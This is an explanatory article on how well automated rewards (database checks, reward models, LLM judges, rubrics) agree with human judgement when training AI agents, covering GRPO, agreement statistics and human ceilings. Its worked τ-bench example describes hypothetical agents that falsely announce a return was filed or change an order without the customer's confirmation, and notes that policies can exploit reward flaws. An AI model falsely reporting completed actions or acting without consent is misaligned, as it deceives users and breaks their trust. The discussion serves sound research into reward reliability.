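# How well automated rewards agree with human judgement in training AI agents

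## The rewards used in training and the human judgements they stand for

An automated reward is a numerical score that a computer program or an AI model gives to a language model's output during training. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, which trains the model to produce outputs more like those that scored well. This is a large part of how a text predictor becomes a conversational assistant or an agent, which is a model that acts through software tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a shop's order database.

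Training a model can involve too many outputs for people to score themselves. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run of 10,400 training steps with 512 outputs in each, or about 5.3 million scores. No team of raters can read that much at the pace of a training run. The developer therefore writes a program or trains a model to produce the scores, and hopes they are close to those a careful person would give.

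### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs or actions. In each round of training, the policy generates several outputs for a prompt, which differ because generation involves chance, and the reward scores each one. An update then changes the model's internal parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The next round uses the updated policy. For an agent, the score usually applies to a whole trajectory, which consists of every observation, every action and the final result on one task.

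OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for later systems. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine outputs for the same prompt. The developers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. During this stage only the reward model scored the answers, and people judged the policy once it was finished.

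A common update rule today is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which DeepSeek still used for the reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). GRPO compares each output only with the other outputs to the same prompt. If the policy generates $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of output $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

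Training makes an output more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero. *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16 outputs. If 8 of the 16 pass a test and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. If only one output passes, its advantage is about 3.9. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as one of the method's biases that advantages grow when nearly all answers to a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, because the standard deviation is then small. If all 16 outputs are bad but the test wrongly accepts one, that false positive is reinforced almost four times as strongly as a correct pass in an evenly split group.

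Because GRPO subtracts the mean reward within each group of answers to a prompt, adding ten points to every answer's reward changes nothing, and a group whose answers all score the same provides no training signal. A reward that cannot rank the answers to a single question is therefore useless for GRPO, even if it is very good at separating strong answers to one question from weak answers to another.

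Three other methods are common in the literature. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect and uses that prediction where GRPO uses the group mean. Like GRPO, it limits how far a single update can move the policy. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of better and worse answers, using the policy's own probabilities as the score instead of a separate reward model. In best-of-N, the developer samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, without any training.

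Such methods can include a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is meant to keep the policy from drifting towards outputs for which the reward is no longer reliable. Developers have weakened the penalty over time. Its coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations now drop the term.

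### The kinds of automated reward

Early rewards for generated text counted the words an output shared with a reference text. Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *REWARD MODELS ARE METRICS IN A TRENCH COAT* that policies trained on these rewards produced disfluent text that scored well. Today's rewards are much better, but they measure different things and can disagree even on a single example.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. In one of them a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow one return or one exchange per delivered order. If she can have only one, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know the saving both ways. Her instructions describe her as in debt, sad and very brief.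 The right ending is a return of the water bottle, and the agent must tell her two figures, 54.04 and 41.64 dollars. Suppose the policy produces four conversations:

- **Confirmed return.** The agent gives both figures, asks her to confirm and files the return.
- **Unconfirmed return.** The agent gives both figures and files the return without asking.
- **Rounded return.** The agent tells her that she can save 54 or 42 dollars, asks her to confirm and files the return.
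- **Empty promise.** The agent sympathises at length, gives both figures, asks her to confirm and announces that the return is on its way. It never calls the tool that would file it.

*Program checks* compute the reward from fixed rules. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a program compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers and ran test cases on competition code. Another rule rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between the right tags. DeepSeek also added a reward for the share of words in the target language, because the model kept mixing English and Chinese. The language reward lowered performance slightly, but the developers kept it because people found the output easier to read.

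The check in τ-bench multiplies the results of two such rules. The final database must be identical to the annotated one, and the agent's messages must contain the required strings. The confirmed and unconfirmed returns both earn 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be "necessary but not sufficient" for success, and they give the example of a return made without the customer's confirmation. A reward of 1 does not seem strictly necessary either, since the rounded return earns 0 only because the agent's messages lack the characters "41.64". This is a false negative, a good output that the reward rejects.

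Other agent benchmarks check several things separately. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) notes that AppWorld, in which agents write programs to operate nine apps, tests for unintended changes as well as for completion. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) lists three measures for τ²-bench, a later relative of τ-bench: whether the agent conveyed the necessary information, whether the database ended up right, and how well the agent followed procedure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) says the database comparison removes subjectivity from the assessment. This is true of the scoring but less true of the tasks, some of which, according to *J-tau* (2026), remain unsolvable or lack a fixed right answer even after several revisions of τ-bench.

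*Learned reward models* contain no list of rules. They learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, give the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, for the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer depends only on the difference between them. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.8 gives 69% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises $\log(1 + \exp(r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}))$ over the pairs, so the loss is much larger when the model strongly favours the rejected answer than when it favours it slightly.

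The labels can also come from a model. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek used one of its earlier models to compare the two answers in each pair four times, with their order shuffled, and kept 66,000 clear cases. It also matched the lengths of chosen and rejected answers, because a reward model can otherwise learn to favour longer answers. In Mei Davis's case, a reward model that reads only the messages cannot detect that the promised return does not exist, and might well prefer the answer with warmer prose.

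*LLM judges* are language models instructed to grade an output or pick the best of several. A judge can work without preference data of its own, and a developer can show it the tool calls along with the messages. For tasks that programs cannot easily check, *DeepSeek-V4* replaces conventional reward models with a judge that follows written criteria. The judge is the policy itself, which learns to answer and grade together. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust. However, if the model misunderstands a task, the same misunderstanding can affect both the answer and its grade.

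*Rubrics* break the judgement into written criteria and combine the scores. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the reward as a weighted sum, $r(x, y) = \sum_k w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$, where $s$ is the score of answer $y$ on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. The grader is usually an LLM judge. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the judge scores one criterion at a time from 0 to 4. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a model writes new criteria for every prompt and is instructed to avoid any that an answer could meet through keyword stuffing or length alone. The judge then answers yes, partly or no for each criterion. Rubrics let a developer see which criterion an answer failed, but, as *Autorubric* (2026) points out, their scores lack the deterministic verification that a program check provides.

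A 10-point rubric for Mei Davis might give 3 points each for stating both savings, asking before changing the order and completing the return, and 1 point for brevity. The table compares hypothetical scores, with the GRPO advantage in brackets. The reward model and the rubric grader receive only the messages, while the LLM judge also receives the tool calls but not the shop's rules.

| Conversation | Database check | Reward model | LLM judge (of 10) | Rubric |
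|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed return | 1 (+1.00) | 1.2 (−0.05) | 9 (+0.70) | 1.00 (+1.27) |
| Unconfirmed return | 1 (+1.00) | 0.6 (−1.25) | 8 (+0.30) | 0.70 (−1.50) |
| Rounded return | 0 (−1.00) | 1.1 (−0.25) | 9 (+0.70) | 0.85 (−0.12) |
| Empty promise | 0 (−1.00) | 2.0 (+1.54) | 3 (−1.71) | 0.90 (+0.35) |

Under the database check, the policy learns to skip the confirmation as readily as to ask for it. Under this reward model, it learns to make empty promises, and the one faultless conversation is not reinforced. The rubric ranks the faultless conversation first but still slightly reinforces the empty promise. Much of this depends on what each grader is shown. If the rubric grader saw the tool calls, it would lower the empty promise's score from 0.90 to 0.60. For this reason, developers often combine several kinds of reward, but they must then decide how much weight to give each one.

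### What people judge when they judge quality

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the assumption behind reinforcement learning from human feedback: an unknown "ground truth" reward encodes what people want, and the reward model is a proxy for it. This assumption is convenient for proofs, but in practice human judgement has several parts, which can conflict.

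The InstructGPT team aimed for a model that was helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness meant following the instruction and working out what the user intended by it. Measuring honesty would have required comparing the model's output with its "belief", which nobody could observe, so the team instead measured truthfulness, or whether statements about the world are correct. For harmlessness, the team first asked labellers whether an output was potentially harmful, but this required too much speculation about later use, so the team switched to narrower questions, such as whether the text denigrates a protected group. These aims can conflict, for example when a user asks for something dangerous. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that helpfulness took priority during training, while in the final evaluation labellers put truthfulness and harmlessness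 first.

Agent tasks add further dimensions. Task success means that the agent did what the task required. Side effects are changes that nobody asked for, such as cancelling a second order. Fitness for use roughly means that a person could rely on the result as it stands and would willingly work with the agent again. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks. Besides success, the participants rated the agent's efficiency, the number of questions it asked, the effort of answering them, its human-likeness, the flow of the conversation and their willingness to use it again, none of which the database check measures.

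Whose judgement the reward is supposed to match also matters. A user reacts at the end of the conversation, while an expert knows the rules and takes the time to check the full record. According to Yao and colleagues, end users can judge whether the agent resolved the request, and domain experts can judge whether it followed the rules. Mei Davis would probably approve of the empty promise until her refund failed to arrive, and she might not mind the unconfirmed return at all. An expert with the tool log would reject the promise immediately and mark the missing confirmation as a breach. In one of the airline tasks, by contrast, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The airline forbids this, so the agent should refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking, and the customer may leave annoyed even if the agent did everything right. Paid labellers differ from both users and experts,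 since they usually did not write the prompt and have to guess what its author wanted.

The results of a program check can differ widely from users' judgements. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. These percentages are not the check's error rates, because some of the tasks are faulty, some of the disputed passes may be correct refusals, and the participants were crowd workers playing a role who claimed no expertise in airline or retail policy.

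Anyone who trains a model on such scores needs to know how closely the scores agree with human judgement, which people they agree with, and what the model learns from any disagreement.

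## Measuring agreement between a reward and human judges

To measure agreement, a developer collects human labels for a sample of outputs, runs the reward on the same outputs and computes a statistic from the two sets of scores. Each step can change the result considerably. According to *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), researchers have validated automatic measures of text quality using different tasks, different statistics and human judgements of varying quality, and their results often conflict. A reported correlation of 0.8 therefore means little unless readers also know which outputs, judges and statistic it is based on.

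### Collecting the human labels

The outputs should be on-policy, meaning that they come from the policy at its current stage of training, because the reward will have to score those outputs. Samples from older or much weaker models tend to make the reward look better than it is. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) recommends that researchers keep collecting judgements on the newest systems, whose outputs are presumably close in quality. If the reward is for GRPO or best-of-N, the sample also needs several outputs per prompt. A developer who labels one output for each of 500 prompts cannot check whether the reward correctly ranks answers to the same prompt.

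The raters should be the people whose judgement the reward stands for, whether users, experts or paid labellers. Their skill also affects how noisy the labels are. The Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares automatic translation scores with human ones every year, replaced crowd workers' overall scores with error counts by expert translators. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, consider the experts' scores more reliable, so a small difference between two translations' scores is more likely to reflect a real difference in quality. Gehrmann argues that automatic scorers already outperform non-expert raters in many cases. If so, low agreement between a reward and crowd workers may be due to errors in the workers' ratings.

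Raters can either choose the better of two answers or rate each answer on a scale. Choosing is easier to do consistently, since two people with the same opinion may still use a five-point scale differently, and Bradley–Terry reward models learn from choices. But a choice does not show whether both answers were good or both were bad, and it cannot be used to compare answers to different prompts. Choices are enough to check a reward for GRPO or best-of-N, but a developer who wants to filter a dataset or set a pass mark needs ratings or pass/fail labels. In either format, raters need a way to call two answers equal. Otherwise, they will favour one of them at random, and the reward's agreement score will drop when it fails to predict which one.

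A single question about overall quality leaves each rater to decide how much accuracy, tone and brevity matter. Asking about each aspect separately makes a disagreement easier to explain. As *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) points out, a low correlation may mean only that the automatic score measured a different aspect from the one the person judged. In the case of Mei Davis, the τ-bench customer with the water bottle, nobody should expect a database check to correlate with ratings of politeness. However, raters do not always answer separate questions independently. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017), ratings of naturalness and quality correlated at 0.81. A reward for honesty could likewise correlate with honesty ratings only because raters give high honesty marks to any answer they like. To rule this out, a developer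 can check whether the reward correlates more strongly with the honesty ratings than with the others.

Raters should not know which model wrote an answer or what score the reward gave it. The order of the answers should be random, since order can influence both people and LLM judges. Several raters should independently judge at least some of the answers. Without these repeated labels, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from the reward and how much from the raters.

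### The human ceiling

Human judges misread answers, lose concentration and change their minds, so even a perfect reward would not match their labels exactly. The human ceiling is the highest agreement a reward could reach with a given set of labels.

For ratings, the usual model is $H = T + E$. Here $T$ is the average score that an answer would get from very many raters, and $E$ is the random error in one person's rating $H$. The reliability $\rho$ of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from $T$. A perfect reward would equal $T$, and its correlation with the ratings would be

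$$\text{corr}(T, H) = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{sd}(T)\,\text{sd}(H)} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(H)}} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

If half of the variance in the human ratings is error, their reliability is 0.5, and even a perfect reward correlates with them at only $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. More generally, the attenuation formula is $r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_{\text{human}}\,\rho_{\text{reward}}}$, where $\rho_{\text{human}}$ and $\rho_{\text{reward}}$ are the reliabilities of the ratings and the reward. A reward that always gives the same answer the same score has a reliability of 1, whereas an LLM judge whose grade varies from run to run has a lower one. A consistent reward that correlates at 0.5 with ratings of reliability 0.5 would correlate at about 0.71 with the average opinion.

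The correlation between two people who rate the same answers independently estimates $\rho$, the reliability of one rater. Averaging $k$ raters increases the reliability to $k\rho / (1 + (k-1)\rho)$. If one rater has a reliability of 0.5, the average of three has a reliability of 0.75 and a ceiling of 0.87, and the average of 25 has a reliability of 0.96 and a ceiling of 0.98.

A similar calculation works for votes between two answers. Suppose that each judge sides with the majority view 80% of the time. Two judges agree if both side with the majority or both depart from it, which happens in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of cases. A perfect reward always picks the majority view, so it agrees with a single judge 80% of the time, and this is the ceiling rather than the 68%. A reward that matches 74% of single votes agrees with a judge more often than another judge would, but it still picks the minority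 answer in one pair in ten, because $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. If the developer uses the majority of three votes as the label, the ceiling rises to about 90%.

In SEAHORSE, a large collection of human judgements about summaries, raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. On the same assumptions, this implies a ceiling of about 84% on a judge's accuracy. When Gehrmann had language models judge whether summaries were faithful to their source articles, their accuracy was between 70% and 74%, about as good as another human rater but well below the ceiling. Two of the models agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, so they seem to make many of the same mistakes, which makes agreement between two LLM judges weak evidence that either is right.

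These calculations assume that human errors are random and unrelated to the reward. If raters and the reward both favour long answers, for instance, the formula counts the shared bias as part of the true score. This makes the reward look more accurate than it is, and collecting more ratings from the same people does not correct the problem.

Another approach is to treat the reward as one more rater. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) correlated each of 36 participants' ratings with the average of the others' and did the same for a judge based on OpenAI's GPT-5. The judge correlated better with the group than 29 of the 36 participants did, and about as well as the average of two random participants. Averaging more people improved the correlation substantially, but averaging several runs of the judge improved it only modestly, presumably because the runs share most of their errors.

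Noise in human ratings does not always explain a reward's low agreement with them. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 answers, and their ratings correlated with each other at 0.967 on average. At that level, a judge could reach a correlation of up to 0.98 with even a single annotator's ratings. If an LLM judge disagrees with these ratings, the error is almost certainly in the judge.

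Noise can also hide a judge's mistakes. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model, on sentence pairs that five people had each labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the people agreed with each other at 0.70 and the model agreed with their majority at 0.72. The model looks as good as a person partly because a majority is easier to match than an individual, as calculated above. On the 58% of pairs that all five people labelled the same way, the model still missed 11% of the labels. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting agreement separately for clear and contested items. Mistakes on the clear items are the most worrying, because human noise cannot explain them.

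### Choosing a statistic

Translation researchers have compared automatic scores with human ones in a yearly shared task since 2007, and they discovered most of the problems with the common statistics for measuring agreement. Reward-model researchers have made little use of this work. In a citation analysis by Gehrmann, fewer than 10% of the citations were from one field to the other.

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of answer pairs that the reward puts in the same order as people do. Guessing gives 50%. *Kendall's τ* expresses the same information on a scale from −1 to 1. With $C$ pairs in the right order, $D$ in the wrong order and no ties, it is $(C - D)/(C + D)$, so an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a τ of 0.5. *Pearson's r* measures how closely the scores follow a straight line:

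$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

*Spearman's ρ* is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores, so it ignores the shape of the relationship. The further an answer is out of place, the more it lowers ρ. Pearson's r is sensitive to outliers. In an example by Deutsch and colleagues, adding one extreme point to a noisy set of scores produced an r of 0.99, while τ was 0.82.

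Pearson's r, computed among the $G$ answers to a single prompt, measures how well the GRPO advantages match those that human scores would have produced. If $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$ and $z_i$ is its human score standardised in the same way, then $r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i z_i$. For best-of-N, only the top-scoring answer matters, so the natural measures are how often the reward picks the answer that people like best and how much quality is lost when it does not.

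None of these statistics detects a reward that is too strict or too generous overall. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an LLM judge gave an average of 3.50 out of 5 on one dimension where human experts gave 4.59, yet the two sets of scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.70. A constant offset does no harm in GRPO, but it would do harm if the developer kept only answers that score at least 4.

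For rewards that accept or reject an output, the main statistics are precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of accepted outputs that are really good, and *recall* is the share of good outputs that the reward accepts. False positives lower precision, and false negatives lower recall. *Cohen's kappa* corrects simple agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the reward and the human judges each label an output good. Correcting for chance matters when one class is much larger than the other. If the judges rate only 10% of outputs as good, a verifier that rejects everything agrees with them 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

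Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs from a weak policy, which succeeds 10% of the time, and from a stronger one, which succeeds 50% of the time.

| | Weak policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs accepted | 90 of 100 | 450 of 500 |
| Bad outputs accepted | 45 of 900 | 25 of 500 |
| Simple agreement | 94.5% | 92.5% |
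| Cohen's kappa | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 67% | 95% |

For the weak policy, a third of the outputs that earn the reward are bad, even though simple agreement is higher than for the stronger policy. Precision therefore has to be measured on the current policy's outputs, since a balanced test set can make it look far too high. Kappa is less informative here because it treats false positives and false negatives alike. Elangovan and colleagues note that researchers developed measures of this kind for human raters, who are interchangeable and make mostly random mistakes, whereas a machine's mistakes are more systematic. This matters in training because a policy can learn to exploit a systematic mistake.

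*Ties* complicate all the ranking statistics. In the WMT data for 2022, up to 53% of the pairs of translations of the same sentence had equal human scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error. A scorer based on GPT-4 tied on 47% to 70% of pairs, depending on the language, while two scorers with continuous outputs almost never tied. Deutsch and colleagues show that the usual statistics handle ties badly. Suppose people give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One scorer gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which is wrong about one of the 15 pairs. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which is wrong about six pairs because it gives different scores to the four equal translations. A common version of Kendall's τ is almost the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77. If a tie counts as correct when the human scores are also tied, their accuracies are 93% and 60%.

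Tied scores can also inflate the average correlation. When a scorer gives every answer in a group the same score, the correlation for that group is undefined, and researchers usually leave it out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded one scorer's outputs more coarsely, which removed many of the difficult groups and increased the scorer's correlation by a large margin. A report on within-prompt agreement should therefore include the number of prompts left out.

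In GRPO, giving different rewards to answers that people consider equally good can do more harm than giving equal rewards to answers that people rank differently, which at worst leaves a prompt without a training signal. If three equally good answers receive rewards of 0.700, 0.701 and 0.702, dividing by the standard deviation produces advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, the same as for rewards of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

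*Restricted range* means that the outputs in a sample vary little in quality, which tends to lower the correlation between a reward and human scores. Suppose a reward correlates at 0.6 with human scores over a broad sample. If the developer keeps only a middle group in which human scores vary half as much, and the reward's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to about 0.35 even though the reward is no worse. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found that ROUGE, a score based on shared words, had a correlation with human judgement near 0 when it compared summarisation systems with similar scores. Earlier tests had made ROUGE seem acceptable because they also included systems with very different scores. A developer can therefore compare two rewards' correlations only if both rewards were tested on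 the same outputs.

### Agreement within prompts, across prompts and between systems

The most important choice is often which scores to compare with each other. Suppose a policy gives three answers to each of two prompts. Prompt A is easy and prompt B is hard, so people rate every answer to A above every answer to B.

| Answer | Human score | Reward | Advantage from the reward | Advantage from human scores |
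|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 8 | 0.7 | −1.22 | +1.22 |
| A2 | 7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 6 | 0.9 | +1.22 | −1.22 |
| B1 | 3 | 0.1 | −1.22 | +1.22 |
| B2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B3 | 1 | 0.3 | +1.22 | −1.22 |

Over all six answers, Pearson's r is 0.84, which most people would consider very good. But the reward gets every comparison within a prompt wrong, and the within-prompt correlation is −1. GRPO would make the worst answer to each prompt more probable and the best answer less probable, and best-of-N would pick the worst answer to both prompts.

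The pooled figure is high because the reward correctly scores the answers to A above the answers to B, and about 90% of the variance in the human scores lies between the two prompts. Ranking statistics are lower but still show positive agreement. The pooled Spearman correlation is 0.54, and the pooled pairwise accuracy is 60%, because the reward correctly orders all nine pairs that compare an answer to A with an answer to B but gets all six pairs within prompts wrong.

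A reward that ignored the answers could do even better. If it gave 0.8 to anything written for prompt A and 0.2 to anything written for prompt B, its pooled correlation would be 0.95. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, built "sentinel" scorers of this kind to test the methods used to evaluate translation metrics. One of them, as *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) explains, reads only the sentence to be translated and gives all its translations the same score, so a sound statistic should rank it near the bottom. Rewards can be checked the same way. If a score computed from the prompt alone achieves nearly the same correlation as the reward, the correlation is almost no evidence that the reward can tell good answers from bad ones.

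Real data show a milder version of the same problem. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a GPT-5 judge score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores when all answers were pooled, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect choice would have given. The reference scores came with the dataset rather than from new human votes, so the study is better evidence of how far the two correlations can diverge than of how well GPT-5 agrees with people.

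Much of the loss came from ties, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Landesberg then asked the judge which of two answers was better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. The sample included 500 very easy pairs, which inflate both percentages, but the judge could evidently distinguish between many answers that it had scored equally out of 100.

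Some uses of a reward, however, depend on the differences between prompts. A developer who wants to keep the best 30% of a large set of answers as training data has to compare answers to different prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained small reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Some of the models also learned to match the average rating of each prompt's answers. These models had slightly lower within-prompt accuracy than the others (75.3% against 76.1%), but the answers they selected had a mean rating 0.12 points higher. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average reward left every within-prompt ranking unchanged but lowered the quality of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six larger reward models in the study.

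The share of variance that lies between prompts also differs greatly across datasets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate it at about a quarter for the ratings in HelpSteer and close to zero for those in its successor, HelpSteer2, so a pooled correlation from either dataset is not comparable with the 0.47 from the Chatbot Arena prompts.

Agreement can also be measured on whole systems, by averaging each model's scores over many prompts and checking whether the reward and people rank the models in the same order. Agreement is much easier to achieve at this level because random errors cancel out. Suppose one model's answers are better than another's on all of 100 prompts, and the reward orders each pair correctly only 60% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will favour the better model on more than half of the prompts about 97% of the time. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument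 Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlation between LLM judges and human raters on single answers ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. After averaging by model, agreement rose substantially and reached 0.78 for guardedness, but it remained poor for deference. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) similarly found much lower correlations for single translations than for translation systems.

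Systematic errors do not cancel out. In the two-prompt example, one model could have written A1 and B1, a second A2 and B2, and a third A3 and B3. People would then give the three models average scores of 5.5, 4.5 and 3.5, while the reward would give them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, reversing the ranking. A good system-level correlation is useful for maintaining a leaderboard, but it does not show that the reward can rank several answers from one policy, as training requires.

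The right measure thus depends on what the developer will do with the reward:

| Use of the reward | Agreement to measure |
|---|---|
| Training with GRPO | Pearson's r and pairwise accuracy within prompts, with the share of ties |
| Best-of-N | How often the reward picks the best answer, and how much of the possible improvement it achieves |
| Accepting or rejecting agent trajectories | Precision and recall on the current policy's outputs |
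| Filtering data across prompts | Mean human rating of the outputs that the reward selects |
| Comparing finished models | Rank correlation between systems, including systems that are close in quality |

### Legitimate disagreement

The human ceiling calculation treats every difference between raters as an error. This is reasonable when raters are judging whether an agent filed the right return, but many requests have no single best answer. Of two people who ask for a metaphor about time, one may prefer a river and the other a weaver, and neither is wrong.

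In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used far more raters per answer than usual. They took 50 open-ended prompts from real conversations with chatbots and collected 25 independent ratings, from 1 to 5, for each of 15 answers per prompt, for a total of 18,750 ratings. For ten pairs of answers per prompt, 25 people also said which answer they preferred and how strongly, adding 12,500 labels. People often disagreed about which answer was better, and for some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly over all the options.

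Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human ratings with scores from six leading reward models, four LLM judges and 56 language models. For the language models, the score was based on the probability each model assigned to the answer. All three kinds of score agreed less well with the human ratings on answers of similar quality, and on answers that divided the raters, than on the full set. The researchers attribute this to developers training reward models mostly on pairs with a clear winner. When two answers are different but equally popular, the reward model still gives them different scores, and training then favours one for no good reason.

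This concern is well founded, especially for GRPO, which magnifies small differences in reward, but the drop in correlation is weaker evidence for it than it may seem. To find answers of similar quality, the study removed those with unusually high or low human ratings. Narrowing the range of ratings in this way would have lowered the correlation even if the reward models were just as accurate on the remaining answers. For the contested answers, the human average is also less certain, because 25 widely scattered ratings give a less precise average than 25 similar ones. A more direct test would take pairs of answers that people rated equally and check whether the reward models score them further apart than their usual random error would explain.

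Raters may split because they are guessing or because they have firm but opposite preferences. Repeating the question can distinguish the two, since random errors, as Elangovan and colleagues observe, do not reproduce. If the same raters give the same answers a week later, they have different preferences. For questions of taste, Elangovan and colleagues suggest comparing the whole distribution of human labels with that of the machine's labels instead of reducing each to a majority label.

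A Bradley–Terry reward model can represent disagreement among people to some extent. If 60% of people prefer the first of two answers, its score should be about 0.4 higher than the second's. A developer can check this by collecting many votes per pair and testing whether answers with a predicted 60% chance of being preferred are preferred 60% of the time. Statisticians call this property calibration. Gehrmann criticises reward-model benchmarks for leaving it out and reporting only how often the model picks the right answer.

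Even a well-calibrated reward gives an answer the same score whoever is asking. Suppose that 60% of customers always prefer brief replies and 40% always prefer detailed ones. A reward that always scores brief replies higher agrees with 60% of the votes. No reward that ignores who is asking could do better, so it has reached the human ceiling, but it is wrong for the same 40% of customers every time. The overall figure doesn't show this, so the developer has to record who gave each label and compute agreement separately for each group.

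## Reward models and LLM judges compared with people on conversational answers

### Agreement with Chatbot Arena votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, where 6,120 people chose between pairs of answers from 20 anonymous models. They measured the pairwise accuracy of reward models and LLM judges on these votes, leaving out ties. They also ranked the 20 models by each reward's choices and compared this ranking with the human one. The table covers only models and judges from 2024 or earlier.

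| Reward | Votes matched | Spearman correlation with the human ranking of 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Best ensemble of LLM judges | 68.6% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o as a single judge | 67.7% | 0.96 |
| Athene-RM-70B (reward model) | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 59.8% | 0.34 |
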